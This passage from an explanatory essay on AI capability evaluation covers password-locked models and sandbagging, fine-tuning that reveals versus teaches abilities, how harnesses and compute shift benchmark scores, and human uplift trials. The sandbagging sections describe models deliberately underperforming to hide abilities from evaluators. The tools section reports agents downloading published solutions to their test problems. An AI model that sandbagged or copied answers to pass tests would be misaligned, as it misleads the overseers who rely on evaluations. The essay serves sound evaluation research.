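Poor demonstrations were much less effective. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, no matter how many answers were used. An evaluator who didn't know about the password would have seen the score level off and might have mistaken that level for the model's limit. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for some dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which makes a low score less reassuring. The same problem will arise whenever a model is better at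 a task than the people who write its demonstrations.

If evaluators have no good demonstrations but can check answers, they can use reinforcement learning. This restored most of the hidden ability in programming and explaining code errors. It worked less well in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model then produced too few correct answers to reward.

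These experiments may make elicitation look easier than it is. A brief round of fine-tuning had hidden the ability, so another brief round might easily restore it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained tiny models that were locked from the beginning, on an artificial task of applying simple functions in order. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the total was still small. The researchers had also trained the locked models to do the task well when given the password. In an ordinary model, an ability picked up in pretraining and rarely used since could be harder to bring out.

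Evaluators also have to consider that a model may underperform deliberately, which they call sandbagging. Partly for this reason, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, repeated the test with versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One correct demonstration fully restored the locked models' performance, but it also improved some models that nobody had locked. A sudden improvement after one example is therefore poor evidence that someone hid an ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that evaluators can recover part of a locked ability without training, by writing the opening words of the model's answer for it.

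### When fine-tuning starts to teach

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that fine-tuning had revealed an ability because they had hidden it themselves. With an ordinary model, the evaluator sees only that it failed before fine-tuning and succeeded afterwards, so it can be unclear whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. For example, Davidson and colleagues include fine-tuning on scientific text in their table as an enhancement of an existing model, while Greenblatt and colleagues cite the same work as an example of training that teaches new capabilities.

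Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that a capability is latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. The researchers took a pattern associated with step-by-step reasoning from a model with 14 billion parameters and added an adapted version to one with 7 billion. The smaller model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 8.0% to 20.1%, slightly more than the 17.9% it reached when prompted to reason step by step.

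Steering raised scores much less where the ability seemed to be missing. Gemma-2-2B's score on GSM8K rose only from 5.8% to 9.5% with a pattern from a larger model, while Gemma-2-9B's rose from 3.0% to 60.1% with a pattern from the smaller model.

This definition is easy to apply, but it classifies abilities by the method that brings them out. If no prompt or pattern could be found that got a model to program, but a single demonstration did, the ability would count as absent, even though one demonstration could hardly have taught the model to program. Steering can also depend on earlier training, as in another experiment where the pattern came from comparing a base model with its post-trained version. Balasubramanian and colleagues call their definitions incomplete.

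Another approach is to measure how much the model learns from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up how much worse the model predicts each training answer, just before it trains on that answer, than the finished model predicts new ones:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model has trained on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 5 bits per answer, which is a probability of 1/32 for the right answer, and both end at 1 bit, a probability of 1/2. The first reaches 1 bit after a single example, so its total is 4 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its total is about 2,000 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had far more to learn.

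When a model can already respond in several ways, one example can be enough to show it which one the evaluator wants. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one demonstration shows which is wanted. Teaching a model something new takes more examples because they have to cover the material. If an ability depends on 50 separate facts and each example contains one of them at random, a model that starts with none of them will need about 225 examples on average to cover them all.

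*Bits That Count* reports that in real language models, bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a comparable level. A few bits from one example were often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two short sentences. Most of the information behind those gains must already have been in the other weights.

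The most direct test is to compare the model with one that has to learn the ability from scratch. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) did this with small models that wrote stories. The researchers fine-tuned a model until it could no longer handle stories with a plot twist, then trained it on such stories again. It recovered the ability from far fewer examples than a control model needed to learn it, which suggests that the first round of fine-tuning had mostly hidden the ability. Few evaluators could make this comparison for a large commercial model, because they would need a second model that lacked only that ability.

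Even a large difference in the number of examples doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. A Spanish speaker learns Portuguese much faster than someone who speaks only Japanese, but she still has to learn it. Likewise, a model may need few examples because it already has the ability or because it has most of the parts. Early gains can also come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Their measure also depends on the training algorithm, and they don't specify how many bits separate eliciting an ability from teaching it.

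If training on one demonstration restores a programming ability, the model almost certainly had it already, but if the model needs a library of new text, the training has probably taught it something. Between these extremes, an evaluator can say more by reporting the effort required than by deciding whether training revealed the ability or created it. From a report that "the model failed with our best prompts and tools, and succeeded after fine-tuning on 50 expert solutions", a developer can learn who could obtain the ability and roughly what it would cost them. If 50 solutions are enough to make a model useful for an attack, anyone who has the weights and can write or buy those solutions is a threat in either case.

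## How much tools, harness and computing budget change results

Evaluators try more than one harness because a poor one could make a model seem less capable than it is. Some researchers found that changing the harness moves scores by less than one percentage point on average, while others report a change of nearly 48 points for a single model. Much of this difference comes from how they designed their comparisons.

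### The case for large effects

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters at least as much as the choice among leading models, and they collected many of the largest harness effects to support this. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% with a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. With SEAL, the best and worst of the six leading models were only 4.9 points apart.

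The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models in more than one harness, shows even larger gaps between harnesses. On a small set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a harness built for software work and 34% with a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score also fell 34 points, from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell nearly 48.

Different teams built these harnesses, and they differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own. They chose three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and gave them 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems. Their minimal harness kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. An improved one summarised old steps, offered fewer tools and retried after some failures. The full one also checked each step, watched for repeated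 loops and could return to an earlier state. These are the average scores over two runs:

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model within one harness. The variance across harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance across models.

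Records of the runs suggest that the full harness helped by warning the model about failed edits and newly broken tests while the model could still correct them. With the minimal harness, a model often found a plausible fix but then used up its steps, lost track of earlier results or broke something else in the program.

The experiment is good evidence that a harness can matter, but weaker evidence that the harness changes which model is best. Splitting the variance in the table into the three parts described earlier gives 16.7 for the harness, 1.8 for the interaction and 0.6 for the model. Nearly all of the effect came from better harnesses helping all three models. Zhang and colleagues count six rank reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

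### Repeating the same run

Someone who runs each harness only once can't tell the ordinary variation between runs from an effect of the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?*, by Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han, cites an experiment in which ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Most comparisons of harnesses rely on single runs. Zhang and colleagues ran each of their nine combinations twice, and the two runs never differed by more than one point, which is surprisingly close agreement.

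Liu and Han ran seven models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses that programmers already use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, offers only a command line and never shortens the history. As a control, Liu and Han reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed, and five of the seven in all three.

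Liu and Han first looked at the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which annotators had expected to take a person more than an hour. Swapping the harness changed the outcome on a median of 13% of the tasks, or about six of the 45. Repeating a run also changed the outcome on 13%, while swapping the model changed it on 26%.

These changes mostly cancel out in the total. A model might pass 20 tasks with each of two harnesses, but three of the 20 might be different. After only one run with each harness, an evaluator might conclude that each suits certain tasks. Liu and Han tested this idea with two Qwen models by looking for tasks on which a pair of harnesses produced different results in both runs. In only five of the 12 cases they found was the same harness better both times, about what chance would produce.

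Averaged over the seven models, the three harnesses were within 1.5 points of each other on the hard tasks. A set of 45 tasks is too small to rule out a modest difference for any one model, however. Suppose two harnesses disagree on six tasks. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance that all six would favour the same harness is

2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3%

As with Zhai and colleagues' search agents, a five-to-one split could easily be due to chance, so the evidence would be convincing only if all six results agreed.

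Liu and Han got tighter estimates by running four of the models on 445 other tasks from the same collection. Averaged over those models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model.

Even on the larger set, a single run could mislead about the effect of the harness. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

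### When the harness does matter

The same model gave a very different result on the 45 hard tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 27 tasks in both of its OpenCode runs, and 21 and then 20 in mini-SWE-agent. The averages are 27 and 20.5, so the gap is

(27 − 20.5) / 45 ≈ 14 points

Repeating a run changed the total by at most one task, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap of six or seven. The 90% interval is 7 to 23 points.

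Luck may still explain some of this gap, because it is the largest in 21 comparisons on the hard tasks. If we combine the hard tasks with the other 445, the gap shrinks to about 3 points. OpenCode may help this model mainly on hard tasks.

With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the larger set. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit this limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Liu and Han reran 73 affected tasks with a higher limit, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The gain fits this explanation but was not quite statistically significant.

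A different benchmark reverses the result for this pair. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. Qwen3.8-27B did best in OpenCode, with an average score of 65.1. Yao and colleagues set the output limit to the highest each model supports, which may be why the earlier problem didn't appear, although the tasks were also different.

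Qwen3.8-27B's worst score was 25.9, in a harness called Goose. In the records that Yao and colleagues inspected, the model made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, nearly all of them attempts to read a file with a command called "read" or "read_file". Other models used Goose's command line to read files. Qwen sometimes did this too, but then failed to finish the task.

A defender of the stable-property view can easily explain these cases by saying that Qwen3.8-27B could do many of the tasks, but a low limit or an unfamiliar tool name stopped it. However, its failure to adapt to Goose is also a fact about the model, since other models coped with the same tools.

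### Why the studies disagree

*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, found that the choice of harness had almost no average effect. Agents had to sort scattered records, such as meeting notes, into folders that matched the original hierarchy. Across nine models and five harnesses, no harness raised or lowered scores by more than 0.7 points on average, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. One system's average score varied by up to 0.4 points across three runs, so most of the harness effects were close to ordinary variation.

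The four studies compare as follows:

| Study | Models | Runs of each combination | Effect of the harness | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, chosen for similar strength | 2 | 8.5 to 13 points for each model | 2.5 to 5 points in each harness |
| Liu and Han | 7, of very different strength | 1 to 3 | At most 1.5 points on average on the hard tasks | From 10 to 38 tasks passed out of 45 |
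| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 5 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth | 11 to 46 points in each harness |
| Ou and colleagues | 9, of very different strength | 1, with repeats for one system | At most 0.7 points on average | 27.2 points between the models' averages |

The effects in the table aren't all measured the same way. The gap between the best and worst of seven harnesses will be larger than an average effect, partly because the extremes include some luck. Yao and colleagues had no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of the gap is luck.

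The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models that were nearly equal, while Ou and colleagues' models had average scores from about 55 to 82, so the model was bound to matter more in the filing tasks. Zhang and colleagues' test is closer to the situation of a company choosing among similar leading models, while *InfoOrgBench* is closer to that of someone deciding whether to replace a small model with a leading one.

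The choice of harnesses to compare also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues compared a minimal harness with one that had several additional useful features, while Liu and Han compared finished products. Yet in Liu and Han's comparison, mini-SWE-agent did about as well as Claude Code, even though it also lacks many of those features. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues stopped every attempt after 50 steps, while Liu and Han allowed 300. A harness that helps a model avoid wasted steps makes more difference when the limit is low. In mini-SWE-agent, one model took an average of 141 steps on the hard tasks.

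Some reported effects come from a poor connection between the harness and the test. Liu and Han describe a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point gap mostly reflects the adapter rather than the harness. The gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard could have a similar cause, since a general-purpose harness may handle a programming test badly.

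The evidence supports a narrower claim than the Binding Constraint Thesis. A harness that lacks a feature, sets a tight limit or suits the model poorly can lower the model's score by many points. Once developers have fixed these problems, the choice between two good harnesses usually makes little difference to how many tasks a model completes, at least in the programming and filing tasks where researchers have repeated their runs.

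The choice of harness can still greatly affect cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each task solved in Claude Code cost about three times as much as one solved in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest on the hard tasks.

### Whether rankings survive a change of harness

Even if harnesses have similar average scores, they might rank the models differently. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how often this happens using results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is close to 1 if two harnesses rank models in the same order and close to 0 if one ranking says almost nothing about the other. It resembles a check on whether two examiners agree about the same students. The formula is

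R = (V_model + V_task/n) / (V_model + V_task/n + V_fit + V_rest/n)

V_model is the variance due to differences between models that last across harnesses, and V_fit is the variance due to particular models suiting particular harnesses. V_task reflects models being good at different tasks, V_rest covers everything left over, including luck, and n is the number of tasks. With a great many tasks, the terms divided by n disappear:

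R ≈ V_model / (V_model + V_fit)

R is 0.75 if lasting differences between models account for three times as much variance as fit, and 0.25 if fit accounts for three times as much as lasting differences.

Estimates for the nine benchmarks ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.00 to 0.58 for the lowest estimate and from 0.63 to 0.95 for the highest, because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. But these two intervals don't overlap, so how much the harness matters probably depends on the type of task.

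Adding tasks hardly helps to identify the best model when the main problem is how well each model fits the harness. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing in more harnesses would be a better use of the money. The same benchmarks rank complete systems with a reliability of 0.94 or above, because that ranking doesn't have to predict how a model would do in another harness. It is enough for a buyer who will use one model in one harness.

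This is the strongest statistical support for the system view in these studies. On some benchmarks there may be no useful single ranking of models, although the stable-property view works fairly well on CORE-Bench Hard.

### Weaker models and models trained for one harness

Weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of harness in both *Harness-Bench* and *InfoOrgBench*. In *Harness-Bench*, the correlation between a model's average score and how much its scores varied across harnesses was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B, which had an extreme result. In *InfoOrgBench*, the largest differences between harnesses were 5.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.4 points for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the two models with the lowest averages.

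A high average score can hide a difference between harnesses that users would notice. Yao and colleagues gave partial credit for finished parts of a task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of any model, and that score varied little between harnesses, but the share of tasks it completed in full ranged from 23% to 32%. Choosing the best harness for each model, instead of one for all models, raised full completion on new tasks by about 2.6 points but barely changed the average score. The choice of harness should therefore matter more to an office that needs every part of a report finished than to one that can use an incomplete report.

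Training can also make a model dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while base models varied far less. The weights did not change in the move, so part of what the fine-tuned models had learned was useful only with certain tools and formats.

Commercial models seem to have this problem much less. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set it did about 2 points better in Claude Code, but that lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 of the hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, within the range of its results in the other three harnesses.

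### Tools and internet access

Removing a tool may have little effect if the model can do the same work another way. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, the command line. In both tests, the number of the 45 hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 passed was within one of its usual total.

Internet access mattered much more. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models could browse the web, and in 312 of 439 attempts they downloaded the published solution to their assigned problem. Of these attempts, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The two groups may have had tasks of different difficulty, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much the solutions helped. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked web access.

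Whether internet access gave these models a capability depends on which capability is being claimed. Finding an existing fix is a good method for an employer who only wants the program fixed, but the higher score is misleading if the test is supposed to show that the model can repair a program nobody has repaired before. A copied answer would also fail Harding and Sharadin's requirement of non-coincidence.

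### Computing budget

Using more inference compute doesn't always improve results. When Ou and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort on their filing tasks, the model used 12% more tokens and scored 1.0 point lower, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

They also combined three runs by majority vote on which records belong together, which raised the average by 0.5 points but took three times as much computing. Choosing the best of the three runs for each task would have raised it by about 4.5 points, but that requires already knowing the correct hierarchy.

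Checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems, avoid this problem because a program or an expert can pick out the attempt that worked. In Epoch AI's September 2026 results on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, AI solved two under the fixed budget and five across all attempts. Both counts are useful, but anyone who quotes the higher one should also say how much computing it took.

The effect of a budget can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han stopped Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from reasoning before it answered, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. The 11-point drop is only five tasks out of 45, so this result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

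Some harnesses also use a budget inefficiently. GPT-5.6 Sol cost nearly three times as much to run in a harness called Nanobot as in OpenClaw, but fully completed 25% of tasks, compared with 31% in OpenClaw. It made about 38 calls per task in Nanobot, compared with 11 in OpenClaw. Yao and colleagues found that, with a different model, Nanobot sometimes replaced a tool's results with a summary notice before the model had received them, so the model had to fetch the same material again.

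### Instructions and code written in advance

Developers can write instructions and helper programs once and reuse them, instead of giving a model more time on each task. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models do this for weaker ones on four sets of questions about what people in a story believe or want. A "builder" model saw 5% of the questions with their answers and could write any mixture of prompts, examples and code. The researchers then tested the weaker "target" model on the full set with its weights unchanged.

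GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% with a simple prompt. Across 57 runs using harnesses from different builders, it averaged 76%, and every run beat the simple prompt. The best run reached 91%, compared with 62% for the larger GPT-5.4 without such a harness. GPT-5.4-mini also gained 19 points from harnesses it wrote itself.

GPT-5.4-mini's scores with the simple prompt probably understated its ability. On one set of questions with two possible answers, it scored 41%, which is worse than guessing. Some of its answers may have been in a form the scoring program couldn't read. All 57 harnesses made the model answer in a fixed format, and most also told it to reason step by step. These changes look like elicitation, meaning that they draw out ability the model already had.

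Other gains came from moving the reasoning out of the model and into code. Just over half of the harnesses solved some questions by fixed rules. The questions in one set, BigToM, are about people who did or didn't see something change, and they are regular enough that the best builder's harnesses got every one right. If the code supplies the answer, the score measures the whole system, and a defender of the stable-property view shouldn't count it as evidence about GPT-5.4-mini. The model might do no better on a story that the rules don't fit.

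With the same five builders, the weaker target, GPT-5.4-mini, improved by 26 points, while Gemini-3.5-flash, which started at 76%, improved by 11. Gemini had less room to improve, but instructions written to prevent mistakes can also get in the way of a model that wasn't making them. Its average score fell on two of the four sets, including one where it had scored 98% without help.

The computing budget used to build the harness also mattered. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 71% with harnesses that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at low reasoning effort and 86% with those it wrote at its highest setting. How often the builder tested its harness on the sample questions made little difference. A company could run a strong model at high effort once to write a harness, then use that harness with a cheaper model thousands of times. But these tests covered only one kind of question, and a harness full of rules for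 BigToM would not help with a contract or a broken login page.

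## What people and organisations achieve with the same models

A company that buys access to a model wants to know what its staff will be able to do with it, but Harding and Sharadin's definition covers only what the model itself can do. They set aside claims of the form "a user is able to do X using the model", although they say a complete account should explain how these claims relate to the model's own abilities.

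Uplift is users' success rate with AI minus their success rate without it. If 30% of apprentices can repair the login program with a search engine and 50% can with a model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Uplift can also be negative, for instance if the apprentices waste time disputing correct answers from the model.

Some researchers report a ratio instead, which here would be 50/30, or about 1.67. Ratios can mislead, since rises from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% are both doublings. The best trials also decide at random who gets the AI, because people who choose to use it may have been more capable to begin with.

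### Beginners in biology

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could let beginners do dangerous laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety classifiers.

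The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, though one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

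They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that people with AI are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If half of a group would succeed without AI, a ratio of 1.42 means that 71% would succeed with it. The interval ranges from moderate harm to a large benefit.

Models seem to have helped people get started more than they helped them finish. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. It did best at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. But the models often gave wrong answers in a task on assembling pieces of DNA. In that task, the AI group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

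The participants also needed some things that were hard to get from text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. Using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

Beginners gained much more on biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. One exception was a long-form virology test, where beginners with and without access did about equally well. On many of the tests, beginners with a model scored close to or above the model alone.

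These trials differ in more than one way, so the comparison is rough. But it makes sense that a beginner can more easily use a model's answer when the test requires only an answer. In a laboratory, she also has to recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

### Patients who have to describe the problem

People can get much less out of a model than it achieves alone, even when the task needs no manual skill, as with medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) described medical problems to 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine having these at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used their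 usual methods, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as these participants' odds, so the uplift was negative. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants with a model did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

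Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations, which makes it possible to see where the right answers were lost:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Average number of relevant conditions in participants' final answers (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

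Some were lost because the models didn't have enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out something important. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

Others were lost because participants didn't recognise the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, which is hardly better than the models' suggestions overall.

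Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so part of a doctor's job is to ask. A model that doesn't ask lacks an ability that a good doctor has, and a test that supplies a doctor's full description can't measure that ability. It is therefore fair to compare how models do with the full description and how they do with a few hurried lines from a participant. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

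The ranking of the models is different in each row of the table. Llama 3 did best alone, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and participants with GPT-4o named relevant conditions most often in their final answers. The differences between models in the last two rows could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that the ranking changes. But someone choosing a model for patients would have learned little from the test of the models alone.

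Tests without human participants didn't predict well how people would do with a model's help. A model sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition that fewer than 20% of participants identified with its help. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results.

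Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone. In another, physicians with a language model diagnosed patients only slightly better than those without one, and the model alone did better than both groups.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

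In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed a great deal since.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason.

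Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI would cut her total time from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. But if she keeps the two long tasks out of the study because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the study will find that AI saves her no time.

METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

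### Bottlenecks in organisations

Randomised trials are hard to run when people refuse to be in the group without AI, so researchers also study what happens when companies adopt it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version.

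*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so he and his coauthors compared the change in each developer's output after she started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. For example, if her output rose by 50% and theirs rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be to multiply her output by 1.5/1.1 ≈ 1.36. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026.

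The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Estimates of the average effect over all the months after adoption range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest weren't statistically significant. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about twice its earlier level only after nine months.

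Engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But more lines don't always mean more useful work, because AI agents tend to write longer code than people do.

The extra code put pressure on the people who had to check it. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company responded by handing much of the work to AI reviewers:

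| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of its changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise, so quality didn't drop suddenly. But that measure would miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change.

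Other companies may have trouble further along, between finishing code and getting it to customers. According to MIT Sloan, developers say that AI lets them do in minutes what used to take a day. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at how much of this speed reaches the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared them with similar developers from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of using autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work on their own:

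| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Each figure is the sum of separate estimates for the different kinds of tool. The 180% increase in commits, for instance, comes from adding 36% for autocomplete, 109% for agents that work alongside a programmer, and 34% for agents that work on their own. The autocomplete estimate is for people who started using it in 2022, while the others are for people who adopted agents in 2025. The figures therefore don't describe a single group that went from using no AI to using all three kinds of tool.

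Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. How much extra output can make up for a shortage of effort depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, the formula is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code that arrives from the earlier stage, H is the human effort available to review and release it, and Y is the finished output. If A and H are both 1, Y is 1. Doubling the code without adding human effort raises Y to only about 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to only about 1.26. If the company doubles both the code and the human effort, Y doubles.

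Software may go unused even after it is released. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

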